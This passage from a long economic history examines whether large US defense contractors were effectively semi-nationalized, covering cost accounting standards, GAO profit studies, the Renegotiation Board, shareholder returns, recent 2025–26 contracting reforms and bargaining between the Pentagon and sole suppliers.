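Other officials, called plant representatives, inspected the work, monitored the schedule, kept track of government-owned machines and reviewed subcontracts. Our company might need their consent before ordering its gyroscopes, though less often if the government had already approved its purchasing procedures.

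On major programs the company also had to have a planning system that met the Pentagon's criteria and compared the work planned, the work finished and the money spent. If the company planned to finish $10 million of work by June but has finished only $8 million of it, at a cost of $9 million, it is $2 million behind schedule and $1 million over budget. The Pentagon would see these figures soon after the company's managers did, so it knew more about a supplier's problems than most ordinary customers know.

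### Cost Accounting Standards

Auditors could confirm that a company had spent the money, but it was harder to decide which customer should pay for overhead, meaning shared costs such as headquarters and laboratories.

Suppose a company has a cost-reimbursement defense contract with direct costs of $100 million and a fixed fee of $8 million. It also makes commercial products, which have direct costs of $150 million and sell for $200 million. The two businesses share $50 million of overhead. If the company divides the overhead in proportion to direct costs, the defense contract bears 40 percent of it, or $20 million. If it divides the overhead by number of engineers instead, and 60 percent of them work on defense, the contract bears 60 percent, or $30 million.

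| | Overhead divided by direct costs | Overhead divided by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead charged to defense | $20 million | $30 million |
| Government pays | $128 million | $138 million |
| Profit shown on defense work | $8 million (6.3% of sales) | $8 million (5.8% of sales) |
| Profit on commercial work | $20 million | $30 million |
| Total profit | $28 million | $38 million |

The company gains $10 million by switching methods, without changing what it makes or spends. The defense contract appears slightly less profitable than before because the gain shows up in the commercial business.

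Admiral Rickover's main argument for accounting standards was that nobody could know what contractors earned on government work while each company chose its own way of measuring costs. He guessed that standards might save about $2 billion a year, though by his own argument a reliable estimate was hardly possible without them.

In 1968 the House passed a bill providing for uniform accounting standards, but a Senate committee removed the provision. Many companies feared that the government would force the same bookkeeping on shipyards and electronics makers, though GAO noted that the bill concerned standards for measuring costs, not uniform accounting systems. Senator Proxmire then won an amendment, which became law that July, requiring GAO to study the idea. GAO concluded that standards were feasible, and in August 1970 Congress created the Cost Accounting Standards Board, chaired by the head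 of GAO. In testimony from this period published by Congress, Rickover complained that lobbyists were trying to weaken the standards and that the Defense Department was reluctant to act.

The board issued 19 standards. Large contractors had to disclose their accounting methods in writing, use the same methods for estimates and bills, and charge overhead to the work that caused or benefited from it. A company could still change its methods, but the change could not make the government pay more on existing contracts. The company in the example would have gained nothing by switching halfway through. But the standards did not always determine which method was correct, so the company might have been able to divide the overhead by engineers from the start if it could show that engineers accounted for the cost.

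Congress stopped funding the board in 1980. The standards remained in force, but no board could revise them until Congress created a new one in 1988. The new board sits in the White House budget office, so control of the standards passed from an arm of Congress to the executive branch.

### Costs and decisions

These controls are stronger evidence for Galbraith's sixth mark, detailed government rules on accounting, than for his fifth, guidance on management. A contractor that passed every audit could still choose its own chief executive, set its own dividend and build a factory for airliners.

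The government told a company what to make through the contract's specifications and later changes. It had less say over whom the company hired. It could refuse someone the security clearance needed for secret work, and some contracts required its approval to replace a named project manager. An executive order also required contractors to take affirmative action against discrimination in hiring from 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But the order applied to General Motors as well as to Lockheed, so it is poor evidence that the specialized defense firms had become public bodies. Companies mostly decided for themselves where to invest their own money.

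If a company had no other customers, cost rules could still work much like orders. Suppose a contractor earns an $8 million fee and wants to spend $3 million on advertising that the government won't pay for. General Motors could cover this from car sales, but a company like McDonnell would have to take it out of its fee, giving up over a third.

### Were the contractors like public utilities?

Utility regulators, like defense officials, examine a private company's costs and limit its prices. The economist George Hall compared the two groups' tasks in *Defense procurement and public utility regulation* (1967), a RAND study for the Air Force. Weidenbaum (1992) wrote in *Reducing Regulation of the Defense Industry* that defense belonged on any list of regulated industries, and Koenig (2019), in *Defense Procurement and Public Utility Regulation*, judged Hall's recommendations still workable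 after fifty years.

The two systems calculate profit differently. In simplified form:

utility's revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × capital invested)

contractor's price = estimated costs + (profit rate × estimated costs)

Suppose a utility and a defense contractor can each buy a $10 million machine that lasts ten years and saves $2 million a year in operating costs. After $1 million a year of depreciation, the net saving is $1 million. With an allowed return of 8 percent, the utility earns $800,000 more in the first year, and its customers still pay $200,000 less. The contractor's estimated costs fall by $1 million, so if its profit is set at 10 percent of those costs, it earns $100,000 less on its next contract. It also has to finance the $10 million machine. Utility regulation can therefore encourage too much investment, while defense pricing in the 1960s encouraged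 too little.

The contractors also differed from utilities in ways that have nothing to do with profit:

| | Electric utility | Defense contractor | Government arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules on price? | A public commission | The customer | The government |
| Who decides what the product should be? | Mostly the company | The customer, with the company's advice | The military service |
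| Must it take the work? | Yes, in its territory | Usually not | Yes |
| Who chooses its chief? | The company's board | The company's board | The government |
| Who loses if orders stop? | Mostly customers, through higher rates | Shareholders and workers | Taxpayers and workers |

Defense contractors were more like government arsenals in how they designed products, but more like utilities in how they chose their leaders. Shareholders in a contractor that lost its orders were worse off than shareholders in a utility, which usually had no competitors in its territory. Contractors are therefore better described as regulated businesses than as parts of an agency, though, as Weidenbaum pointed out, their regulator was also their customer. A Pentagon contracting officer represented only the buyer and might badly want the weapon.

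### How strictly did officials apply the rules?

Officials often failed to use the powers they had. Before the 1962 act, the Pentagon had a regulation requiring contractors to certify their cost data, and it told Congress that a law was unnecessary. But GAO examined contracts that the regulation covered and found that the Army and Navy had ignored it in about half of them. This finding helped persuade Congress to pass the act.

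Problems continued afterward. In its third report that year on how the law was being carried out, GAO (1967) reviewed 237 construction contracts and contract changes, worth about $128 million, and found that the Army Corps of Engineers and its Navy counterpart needed to comply better with the act. Officials also often had no clear record of which data a contractor had certified. In one case an appeals board ruled, in effect, that data counted as submitted if the auditors could have looked at them. Keller asked whether a company could turn over 20 file cabinets and call that a submission. In November 1967 the Pentagon changed its regulations to require contractors to identify the data in writing.

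Some companies also resisted. Packard's company, Hewlett-Packard, fought GAO's right to see its records and lost in a federal appeals court in 1967. Rickover told Congress that whole industries refused to comply with the 1962 act.

GAO's later audits give some idea of the cost. In fiscal 1971, GAO found that 28 contracts were overpriced by about $8.7 million, or 4 percent of the roughly $217 million it had examined. It had chosen contracts that already showed signs of trouble, so the figure is a poor guide to contracts in general. GAO's *Pricing of Noncompetitive Contracts Subject to the Truth-in-Negotiations Act* (1977) reported an excess of about $22 million, or 5.5 percent, on contracts and subcontracts worth $400 million, even though officials were generally using the system effectively. These are small shares of the price, but large compared with a negotiated profit of perhaps 10 percent.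 GAO (1988) reported that one contractor had failed to disclose relevant pricing data on 84 of 144 items of purchased material, which raised the price of two contracts by $8.4 million.

The audits also show that the system partly worked, since the government could not have found these overcharges without access to the companies' books. But the right to inspect a company's costs gave the government little control if officials didn't use it or found a problem only after they had paid.

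### Fewer accounting rules

In 2025 and 2026 Congress and the Trump administration relaxed many of these controls. For contracts signed after June 30, 2026, companies have to certify their cost data only if the contract is above $10 million, up from $2.5 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). The new threshold is much higher than the $100,000 Congress set in 1962, which would be a little over $1 million today after inflation.

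Congress also raised the basic threshold for the Cost Accounting Standards from $2.5 million to $35 million. The Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026) estimates that this will exempt about 60 percent of covered business units but keep more than 90 percent of the contract dollars under the standards. The board doubled the threshold for full coverage to $100 million. In its data for 2020–24, that change would have reduced the number of fully covered entities from 773 to 564, but the value of their contracts only from $1.22 trillion to $1.21 trillion.

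The changes therefore matter most to smaller contractors and newcomers, because a company like Lockheed Martin is still far above the thresholds. The board also refused an industry request to relax the rules for long-term contracts under which one company receives a series of orders, reasoning that these can lock the government into a single supplier. Orders under such contracts totaled $262 billion in fiscal 2024, more than a third of federal contract spending. The prototype agreements that the Pentagon has used with AI labs are exempt from the standards altogether.

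The Cost Accounting Standards Board is also removing standards that overlap with generally accepted accounting principles, the ordinary rules for reports to investors. Crowell & Moring's *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411* (2026) describes a rule that removed the standards on paid leave and materials and most of those on buying and depreciating equipment. According to Executive Gov, it removed 68 of the 72 requirements in the four standards. In September the board rescinded a fifth standard, on the use of standard costs for labor and materials. Ordinary accounting can probably replace much of what these standards did, but not the rules on dividing overhead between customers, because investors mainly need to know a company's total profit. Both columns in the overhead example could come from acceptable company accounts.

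The Pentagon may further simplify its data and audit requirements. On July 31 it asked companies how to do so (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Industry Feedback on Contract Accounting Reforms*). Trump had already ordered agencies in April to make fixed-price contracts the default (FedScoop 2026, *Trump orders big change to federal contracting structures*). Under a fixed price, the government has less reason to audit costs during the work, although it still needs cost data to negotiate a price with a sole supplier.

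### Dividends, buybacks and executive pay

While the government was asking for less information about costs, it began to claim more control over what companies did with their profits. In the executive order *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (January 7, 2026), Trump declared a complete ban on dividends and share buybacks by large contractors until they delivered better products on schedule and without overruns.

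The procedure that follows is narrower. The Secretary of War has to identify contractors that paid shareholders while performing badly, producing too slowly, investing too little of their own capital, or giving government work too little priority. A contractor then has 15 days to resolve the problem, and may be able to offer a plan approved by its board. If the Secretary is not satisfied, he can use existing contract remedies or the Defense Production Act.

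The order also requires new terms in future contracts. These would ban buybacks and dividends during any period when the Secretary finds a company's performance or investment inadequate. They would also tie executives' bonuses to delivery and production instead of short-term financial results, and let the Secretary hold their base salaries at current levels, adjusted for inflation.

The older rules let companies decide how much to pay their executives. In 2013 Congress capped the pay that the government would reimburse at $487,000 per employee, a figure that rises over time, but a company could still pay its chief executive $20 million if shareholders covered the rest. Under the new terms, the government could also restrict pay that it doesn't reimburse. This is much closer to Galbraith's fifth mark than an audit is. It affects the shareholders' claim on profits and the board's control of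 pay, both of which had still clearly separated the contractors from public bodies.

It is less certain whether the government can enforce the ban under existing contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order on Defense Contracting* (2026) notes that procurement regulations provide for limits on dividends only in certain cases, such as when the government pays in advance. Contractors could argue that their contracts don't authorize anything broader. The government probably has more freedom with new contracts because a company can refuse to sign them, though refusing could put a company that sells almost entirely to the Pentagon out of business.

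Congress has shown some interest in making the restrictions law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a measure to restrict contractors' buybacks (Jamison 2026, *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*). A statute would be harder to challenge in court than an executive order, and harder for a later president to reverse.

In November Trump issued a further order restricting contractors' dealings with Congress. Companies must report requests from Congress and withhold information that the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to Wakeman (2026), in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*. Presidents normally claim such privilege for the executive branch's own communications, so in this respect the order treats private suppliers somewhat like government departments.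 Galbraith had hoped that treating contractors as public bodies would make them more accountable to Congress, but this order could make them less so. GAO's access to their records, however, rests on a statute, which a president can't repeal by order.

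## Did the contractors earn the profits of private businesses?

If the big contractors were arms of the state, we would expect steady profits set by the government and little risk for the owners. If they were ordinary businesses, we would expect some to have done very well and others badly, depending on how well they judged their costs and their customer. Weidenbaum's figures for a single year couldn't settle this, and in 1969 Congress told GAO to find out what the contractors were earning.

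### What the companies reported

The main results in GAO's *Defense Industry Profit Study* (1971) cover the pre-tax profits of 74 large contractors from 1966 to 1969. GAO compared each company's defense work with its own commercial work of a similar kind, which removed much of the difference in technology that had been a problem in Weidenbaum's comparison. GAO left out General Motors because its commercial sales would have far outweighed those of the other companies.

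| | Defense Department work | Similar commercial work |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of sales | 4.3% | 9.9% |
| Return on total capital | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Return on equity | 21.1% | 22.9% |

Total capital is the money a company's creditors and shareholders have put into it, and equity is the shareholders' part. Neither includes anything the government supplied. Each dollar of equity supported $4.90 of defense sales a year but $2.30 of commercial sales. Profits were 4.3 percent of defense sales and 9.9 percent of commercial sales, so the return on equity was 4.3 × 4.9 = 21.1 percent on defense work and about 9.9 × 2.3 = 22.8 percent on commercial work.

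Like Weidenbaum, GAO attributed the faster turnover to government capital. Contractors held government land, buildings and equipment that had cost about $7 billion, and they also received progress payments. GAO calculated that the return on capital for 12 contracts was 45.3 percent with progress payments and would have been 25.1 percent without them. GAO also found a company that sold the same item directly to the government and to another contractor. The other contractor paid a higher price, which gave the company a profit of 14.2 percent of costs, compared with 10.9 percent on its sales to the government. But the other contractor made no progress payments and took 131 days to pay after delivery, while the government took 29. The company earned 29.7 percent on its capital from sales to the government and 16.6 percent from sales to the other contractor.

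Companies that got little of this capital earned lower returns. GAO also surveyed 61 smaller contractors, whose margin on defense sales was 4.0 percent, almost the same as that of the large ones. But their return on capital was only 7.3 percent on defense work, compared with 13 percent on commercial work.

The average for the 74 large contractors hides the results of the firms that Weidenbaum and Galbraith had in mind, the twelve that worked mainly on aircraft, missiles and spacecraft. Those twelve earned 28 percent on equity from defense and 17.8 percent from commercial work. Nine ammunition makers earned 54.4 percent on equity from defense. The other 53 companies earned 16.9 percent from defense and 23.8 percent from commercial work. The aerospace firms earned higher returns on defense work than on commercial work partly because their commercial business was weak compared with that of the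 other contractors.

Most companies did not keep separate accounts for military work, so they had to estimate how much of their capital it used. GAO went to the companies' plants to check 40 of the 154 questionnaires it had sent out. It thought the results were reasonable but would not certify them as absolutely correct.

### The 146 contracts

GAO also examined 146 completed contracts, worth $4.3 billion, and calculated the capital used in each. The average return was 28.3 percent on total capital and 56.1 percent on equity, about two and a half times what the companies had reported for their defense business as a whole.

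Critics took this as a sign that the questionnaires were misleading. GAO replied that the 146 contracts were not a representative sample. The Pentagon placed more than 180,000 orders of $10,000 or more each year, and GAO had picked the 146 to test whether it could measure capital for individual contracts. Because it chose only finished contracts with a known result, it had probably missed many that were losing money and still in dispute.

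That explains some of the gap but perhaps not all of it. The audited contracts earned 6.9 percent of costs, or about 6.5 percent of sales, which is about 1.5 times the 4.3 percent in the questionnaires. Most of the remaining difference must come from capital, because the auditors attributed much less capital to each dollar of sales than the companies had. The published figures don't show whether these contracts needed less capital or the companies had assigned too much to defense, which would make their defense returns look lower.

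Returns on the contracts ranged from a loss of 78 percent of capital to a gain of 240 percent. The company with the 240 percent gain lost money on two other contracts and made an overall loss on the contracts GAO reviewed.

### How officials set a profit

For negotiated contracts without price competition, officials calculated a target profit from a table of weights. They could allow 1 to 4 percent on purchased parts, 5 to 9 percent on manufacturing labor and 9 to 15 percent on engineering labor, then add a percentage for the risk in the type of contract. Suppose a company expected to spend $50 million on parts, $30 million on manufacturing labor and its overhead, and $20 million on engineers. At 2, 6 and 11 percent, the profit would be $1 million + $1.8 million + $2.2 million = $5 million. Officials might then add 1 percent of the $100 million total cost for a cost-reimbursement contract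 with a fixed fee, making the profit $6 million, or 5 percent for a firm-fixed-price contract, making it $10 million.

This is an administered profit in a fairly literal sense, and on cost-reimbursement contracts the companies more or less received it. On those with a fixed fee, the Pentagon's average target was 6.3 percent, and the companies earned about 5.8 percent after GAO adjusted for expenses the government would not pay. On firm fixed-price contracts they earned about 6.7 percent against a target of 9.8 percent, and on fixed-price incentive contracts they earned 5.3 percent against 9.2 percent. These two kinds made up about 70 percent of the 74 companies' prime-contract sales to the Pentagon. If the companies had hit all their targets, they would have earned 31.1 percent on equity, far more than on commercial work.

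So the government set the profit in advance, but the companies still bore much of the risk of missing it. The average return on capital from defense work stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from year to year, a narrower range than for commercial work, but individual companies' returns in 1969 ranged from a loss of 12 percent to a gain of 96 percent.

The Pentagon's rules could directly change contractors' profits. In 1976 it began to reward contractors for investing in their own facilities, and cut the profit it allowed on costs to compensate. In 1980 it more than doubled the reward on manufacturing contracts without cutting the profit on costs again. According to GAO's *A Proposal for A Program to Study the Profitability of Government Contractors* (1986), this may have given contractors $1.4 billion of unintended profit in a single year, and nobody noticed until the Pentagon's next profit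 review.

### The Renegotiation Board

The government also had a way to take profits back. Before the Second World War, Congress had tried fixed limits, including a 1934 law that capped profits on naval ships and aircraft at 10 percent of the price. In 1942 it turned to renegotiation, which meant reviewing profits after the work was done. This reportedly recovered $11 billion during the war. The Renegotiation Act of 1951, passed during the Korean War, set up an independent Renegotiation Board to carry out these reviews.

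GAO's *Causes of Excessive Profits on Defense and Space Contracts* (1975) describes the procedure. A company with more than $1 million a year of covered sales had to report its costs and profits on them. The Board cleared the obviously harmless cases and sent the rest to a regional office. The law set no fixed ceiling on profits, but required the Board to consider the company's efficiency, its risk, the amount and source of its capital, the difficulty of the work, and its contribution to defense. The Board then decided how much of the profit was excessive, and the company had to refund that amount, less a credit for taxes already paid.

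By June 1974 the Board had made 4,572 such findings, totaling about $1.2 billion, or roughly $54 million a year. In its 1971 study, GAO calculated that even if every refund from 1966 to 1969 had come from the 74 large contractors, their return on capital would have fallen only from 11.2 to 11 percent.

Most of the refunds came from other companies. Of 526 findings against contractors in fiscal years 1970 to 1973, about three-quarters involved companies with total sales under $10 million. Many made uniforms or ammunition parts for the Vietnam War. The Pentagon's demand for military clothing was 28 times greater in 1967 than in 1965, and prices rose even though seven of the clothing contracts GAO examined had drawn an average of 12 bids. Across the 526 findings, the contractors' return on capital averaged about 85 percent before the refunds ordered by the Board and 48 percent after them.

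The Board looked at a company's whole year of government work, so large contractors rarely had to pay. Lockheed could offset a large gain on one program with a loss on another, while a firm with a single contract for overcoats could not. This was reasonable if the aim was to judge a company's overall profit, but it meant the Board had the least effect on the firms that most resembled public bodies.

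The threat of a review may have mattered more than the refunds. *Defense Contractor Profit* (Eilert 2020), a thesis that surveys the research, cites Scherer's finding that executives thought it unwise to keep more than 10 percent profit on an incentive contract. Some companies regularly returned the excess, though no law required it, because they expected GAO to audit anything above 12 percent and Congress to suspect profiteering. The economists Agapos and Gallaway suspected that aerospace companies instead padded their prices so they would have something to give back. A critic replied that companies would have had trouble judging how much to pad, because the Board reviewed a year's total profit, and that padding would have made their bids less competitive.

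The act expired in 1976. The Board lost its funding and shut down in 1979, and two years later Congress stopped applying the old statutory profit limits in peacetime. After that, the government could still recover money if a contractor had given it false cost data, but it had no general power to take back profits just for being too high.

### What shareholders earned

All these returns depend on accounting, and some economists distrust accounting returns altogether. Kaun (1988), in *Where Have All the Profits Gone?*, describes Fisher and McGowan's argument that accounting returns may bear no relation to economic profit, because measuring economic profit would require information about the past and future that outsiders don't have. Other economists thought this too pessimistic. Stock-market returns count only dividends and changes in the share price, so they avoid the problem of dividing a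 company's assets between its military and civilian work.

*Profits of defense contractors* (Stigler and Friedland, 1971) compared a hypothetical investment of $1,000 in each of 54 large contractors, with dividends reinvested, with the same investment in every stock on the New York Stock Exchange. The contractors' stocks were almost twice as profitable in the 1950s and did about as well as the market in the 1960s. Bicksler and Hess later adjusted the comparison for risk and found no abnormal return.

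Trevino and Higgs, whose work Eilert also summarizes, extended the comparison to 1989. From 1970 to 1989, shareholders in the 50 largest contractors of 1979 earned an average of 16.2 percent a year, against 12.5 percent for the Standard & Poor's 500, an index of large companies. An investment in the contractors grew nearly fifteenfold over the period, compared with about eightfold for the index.

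Almost all of the difference arose in the 1970s. In the 1980s the contractors returned 17.9 percent a year and the market 17.7. Choosing companies from a 1979 list favors those that had grown during the 1970s. But the 50 largest contractors of 1969, which an investor could have picked at the time, returned 12.6 percent a year in the 1970s, compared with 7.3 percent for the market.

The study measured risk by beta, which is how far a stock tends to move when the whole market moves by one percent. The contractors' beta was 1.25, not significantly different from the market's 1, so Trevino and Higgs concluded that extra risk did not explain the extra return. If we take 1.25 at face value and assume safe government bills paid 7 percent, investors would have wanted a return of 7 + 1.25 × (12.5 − 7) = 13.9 percent, still well short of the actual 16.2 percent.

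The contractors' beta, which measures how sensitive their shares were to movements in the stock market, matters more to the semi-nationalization thesis than their return. If the state had relieved the contractors of risk, their shares should have had a beta well below 1, but they were at least as sensitive to the market as the average company's.

The companies most dependent on defense were not the best investments either. Trevino and Higgs fitted a curve relating a contractor's return to the share of its sales that came from defense. Returns on the curve peak at a share of about 43 percent and then fall. At 87 percent, Grumman's share, the return is about 12.4 percent a year, roughly the same as the market's. This is weak evidence, because the curve explains only a fifth of the variation and leaves out the conglomerate LTV, an extreme case. Still, it does not support the idea that the Pentagon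 looked after shareholders especially well at the firms that depended on it most.

### Why the two kinds of return disagree

Suppose shareholders have put $100 million into a company that reliably earns $20 million a year, an accounting return of 20 percent. If investors are content with 10 percent, they will bid the shares up to $200 million, and anyone who buys at that price will earn 10 percent. The gain goes to those who owned the shares before the price rose. A company can therefore have a high accounting return for decades while its shares earn an ordinary return. An unusually high stock-market return means that the company did better than investors had expected, or that they required extra return for bearing some risk.

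GAO's *Assessment of the Study of Defense Contractor Profitability* (1986) reports that 84 defense firms earned an average accounting return on equity of 12.8 percent from 1975 to 1983, compared with 9.9 percent for 228 commercial firms. But the defense firms' shareholders earned slightly less in the stock market, 15.9 percent a year compared with 16.5 percent for the commercial firms' shareholders.

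Low expectations may explain investors' gains in the 1970s. If investors still discounted aerospace earnings as the Vietnam War wound down, as they had in 1962, those who kept their shares would have done well once it was clear the companies would survive. Trevino and Higgs tried to explain the year-to-year pattern, with little success.

### The Pentagon's review and GAO's reply

In August 1985 the Pentagon released a large review of contractors' finances. It concluded that defense work had been about as profitable as durable goods manufacturing in the 1970s and more profitable only from 1980 to 1983, which it considered abnormal years. GAO concluded from the same data that defense work had been 35 percent more profitable in the 1970s and 120 percent more profitable from 1980 to 1983.

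They disagreed about two steps in the calculation. The Pentagon counted inventories financed by progress payments as part of the contractor's assets, and added some interest to the contractor's profit to compensate. It then replaced ordinary profit with what it called "economic profit," which deducts a notional interest charge on the contractor's capital.

| Return on assets, defense work and commercial manufacturing | 1970–79 | 1980–83 |
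|---|---|---|
| Usual accounting, as GAO preferred | 19.4% and 14.4% | 23.3% and 10.6% |
| With progress payments counted as assets | 15.2% and 14.3% | 19.4% and 10.7% |
| With economic profit as well | 6.5% and 5.8% | 4.7% and −3.7% |

GAO applied the Pentagon's method to one major contractor's accounts for 1985. The company had operating earnings of $668 million on $4.4 billion of assets, a return of 15 percent. The Pentagon's method added $5.9 billion of progress payments to the assets and charged the company $647 million in notional interest, although its actual net interest bill was $17 million. By this method, the return was 5.2 percent.

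GAO was right about the accounting. The government takes title to the inventories it finances, none of the 36 companies whose practice GAO could identify counted them the way the Pentagon did, and the Pentagon's own 1976 study had left them out. But the Pentagon's first step is a sensible way to measure what the work earned on all the capital it used, whoever supplied it. By that measure, the gap in the 1970s nearly disappears, so most of the contractors' advantage in that decade came from using the government's money. In 1980–83, a large gap remains even by that measure.

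The tax system supplied capital too. Many contractors could defer tax on a long contract until they had finished it. When GAO adjusted for deferred taxes, the defense firms' return on assets for 1975–83 rose from 8.3 to 9.8 percent, and the commercial firms' rose from 6.7 to 7.4 percent.

GAO also found that defense firms' returns varied less over time. The standard deviation of their return on equity, a measure of how far returns stray from their average, was 5.1 percentage points, against 12.2 for commercial firms. This is some of the best evidence for the thesis. But a study by Greer and Liao of 25 aerospace firms from 1963 to 1982 found that defense profits were lower and more volatile than commercial ones, except in 1976–78. The two studies used different companies, years and methods.

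Neither the Pentagon nor GAO could check the figures properly. Only 76 of the 126 companies the Pentagon approached had supplied data, and its accountants returned the original data when they finished. GAO proposed a law requiring the largest contractors to report their profits every year, which would have covered 131 companies at 1985 levels of business. The Pentagon did not conduct another comprehensive study of contract finance until 2023.

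### Profits since the Cold War

*The Excessive Profits of Defense Contractors* (Wang and San Miguel, 2012) matched 110 contractors with civilian firms of similar size in the same industry and year, going back to 1950. The contractors' return on assets was 1.12 percentage points higher on average, and the advantage grew after 1992, when mergers left fewer competitors. But the contractors came from a 2008 list, so the sample left out companies that had failed before then, which would tend to make the industry look more profitable than it was.

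They found no clear difference in operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales), the measure the industry's trade association uses to argue that its members earn less than other manufacturers. A 2009 study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, agreed with the association that margins were lower but judged them adequate, because the companies had invested much less of their own capital. The debate had changed little since Weidenbaum.

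Eilert found that, among large public contractors from 2009 to 2018, those with a greater share of defense sales were more profitable. Neither a company's risk nor its influence as a supplier changed this relationship. The Department of Defense (2023) concluded that the industry as a whole was financially healthy and improving. Army Technology's *US Pentagon must create a level playing field for subcontractors* adds that profit margins and cash generation improved between the 2000s and the 2010s, while contractors spent a smaller share on their own research and on plant and equipment. The Pentagon found the "failing grade" that one industry association gave the defense industrial base in 2022 hard to reconcile with the companies' accounts.

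### Administered profits and private owners

The government's role in shaping contractors' profits supports the view that they were semi-nationalized. Officials set profit targets from a table, and changing the table could raise the whole industry's earnings. Public capital also let companies earn good returns on thin margins. But the companies and their shareholders still bore financial risk, which counts against that view. Companies missed their targets on most fixed-price work, some lost heavily, and their shareholders carried about as much risk as shareholders elsewhere.

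In 1969, Galbraith proposed exchanging the contractors' shares for government bonds. Over the next ten years, the 50 largest contractors of 1969 returned more than twice the 6 percent that such bonds might have paid. Not all of the 50 were specialized enough for his plan, and Lockheed might have earned less if it had been nationalized. But if the companies had done as well under public ownership, taxpayers would have received the gains that went to the shareholders.

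## Who had the upper hand, the Pentagon or the contractor?

Officials took a contractor's profit rate from a table, but they still had to negotiate the cost they applied it to. Once only one company could make a weapon, no outside market set its price. In this kind of market, a bilateral monopoly with one buyer and one seller, the price depends on how well each side could manage without the other. The Aerospace Industries Association complained that the government had "wide-ranging powers to dictate the terms," but many economists thought the contractors had the advantage. If the contractors had been arms of the state, they should have had little bargaining power.

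### How the competition ended

Peck and Scherer doubted that advanced weapons could ever have a true market. They found that the commercial products of the 1950s closest to such weapons in development cost were nylon, color television and the jet airliner, and that government money had gone into the last two. *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) cites this comparison and describes how the Pentagon usually buys a weapon. Two firms compete to develop it, and the winner then produces it in yearly batches, sometimes for as long as 20 years, with a separately negotiated contract for each batch.

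The RAND economist Frederick Moore described the same sequence in the early 1960s. In *Efficiency and Public Policy in Defense Procurement*, he wrote that once the Pentagon had chosen a firm, both sides were committed, and the firm ran almost no risk of losing a major program to a rival. By then the Pentagon had paid for the development and could not recover the money by switching.

Companies therefore had good reason to bid low on the development contract. If a firm expects to earn $15 million on each of four batches of a missile, it can lose up to $60 million on development and still break even. Two evenly matched firms might give up most of that $60 million in their bids, so the government would save on development much of what it later overpaid for production.

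But this works only if the winner has to bear the loss, and under a cost-reimbursement contract the government bore it. In *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, Williamson (1967) drew on Scherer's 1964 study of contractors' incentives and argued that the military services tolerated low estimates and might even add to the contractor's fee later to cover the overrun.

Moore cites a 1959 study in which final costs exceeded early estimates by 70 percent for fighters and 170 percent for bombers. He attributes most such errors to the difficulty of predicting research. That can't be the whole explanation, because honest estimates should sometimes be too high. Moore's own sample of 2,501 cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts was more balanced, with 46 percent finishing below the original cost. But 22 percent cost more than double the original figure, and 91 cost more than ten times as much.

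### Bargaining over a missile

Suppose the contractor that developed a missile can build a batch for $100 million, and the best rival would charge $130 million. The contractor won't accept less than $100 million, and the Pentagon won't pay more than $130 million. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. If they split the $30 million difference evenly, the price is $115 million.

Changing either side's alternative changes the price:

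| Situation | Least the contractor will accept | Most the Pentagon will pay | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100 million | $130 million | $115 million |
| The Pentagon has trained a second source that charges $106 million | $100 million | $106 million | $103 million |
| The Pentagon would cancel if the price went above $110 million | $100 million | $110 million | $105 million |
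| The contractor has no other customers, and $10 million of its costs would continue without the order | $90 million | $130 million | $110 million |
| The Pentagon wrongly believes the contractor's cost is $110 million | $110 million, as far as the Pentagon knows | $130 million | $120 million |

The second source saves the Pentagon $12 million a batch. If training that source costs $30 million, the Pentagon doesn't recover the money until the third batch. It may also lose some of the savings a single producer would have made through practice.

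The last row shows the value of knowing more than the buyer. The law requiring certified cost data was meant to remove this advantage. Williamson doubted that the advantage was the main problem, since most buyers know less about costs than sellers do. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued that a well-informed bargainer tends to be more reasonable, while a poorly informed one holds out. Laboratory experiments had found differences in that direction, but they were not statistically significant.

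Williamson thought the government's negotiators had other handicaps. Their superiors gave them little reward for driving a hard bargain, and they generally had lower status than the executives they negotiated with. A civil servant who insisted on a low price could also look like a bully, because everyone knew the government was the only buyer. These are plausible reasons why the Pentagon might get less than an even split, but Williamson offered them as hypotheses to test.

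### Did the alternatives matter in practice?

The Pentagon sometimes did create a second source, a rival company making the same weapon. Dominy and colleagues report that the original maker of one version of the Sparrow air-to-air missile appeared to have kept its price artificially high until a second company began producing it. The original maker of the Sidewinder missile cut its price sharply in the first two years of competition, and its rival then cut its own price enough to win the third year. These two cases are among the best results. Many studies of second sources left out the cost of setting them up, and two reviews of this research doubted that there would still be savings if that cost were included.

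A second source also needs help from the company it is supposed to undercut. General Electric had little reason to teach Pratt & Whitney to build its engine for the Navy's F/A-18 fighter. That competition produced the second-lowest savings of twelve Navy programs in one study.

Threatening to cancel a program can work even without a second producer. In December 1993, McDonnell Douglas's C-17 transport was late, over budget and falling short of its performance requirements. The Pentagon put the program on probation for two years and invited proposals for another aircraft. Boeing offered a version of its 747 freighter. McDonnell Douglas improved the program enough for the Pentagon to approve 80 more C-17s. The last 100 of the 120 planes originally planned cost $21.8 billion in 1993 dollars, 5 percent below the Air Force's estimate and 17 percent below an independent one. The threat probably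 helped, although the estimates may also have been too high.

The Pentagon's threat to buy a substitute has to be believable. A Navy missile was a possible substitute for the Air Force's JASSM cruise missile, but the Air Force was never likely to buy it, and officials never made JASSM's survival depend on how the two compared. JASSM's average price almost doubled.

Dependence on the Pentagon can weaken a contractor's bargaining position. American shipyards had almost no commercial work in the 1980s, and they bid aggressively for Navy cruisers and landing ships. Both programs had among the highest savings of the twelve in the study. But the yards were also competing with each other, and a dependent company with no rival has less reason to make concessions.

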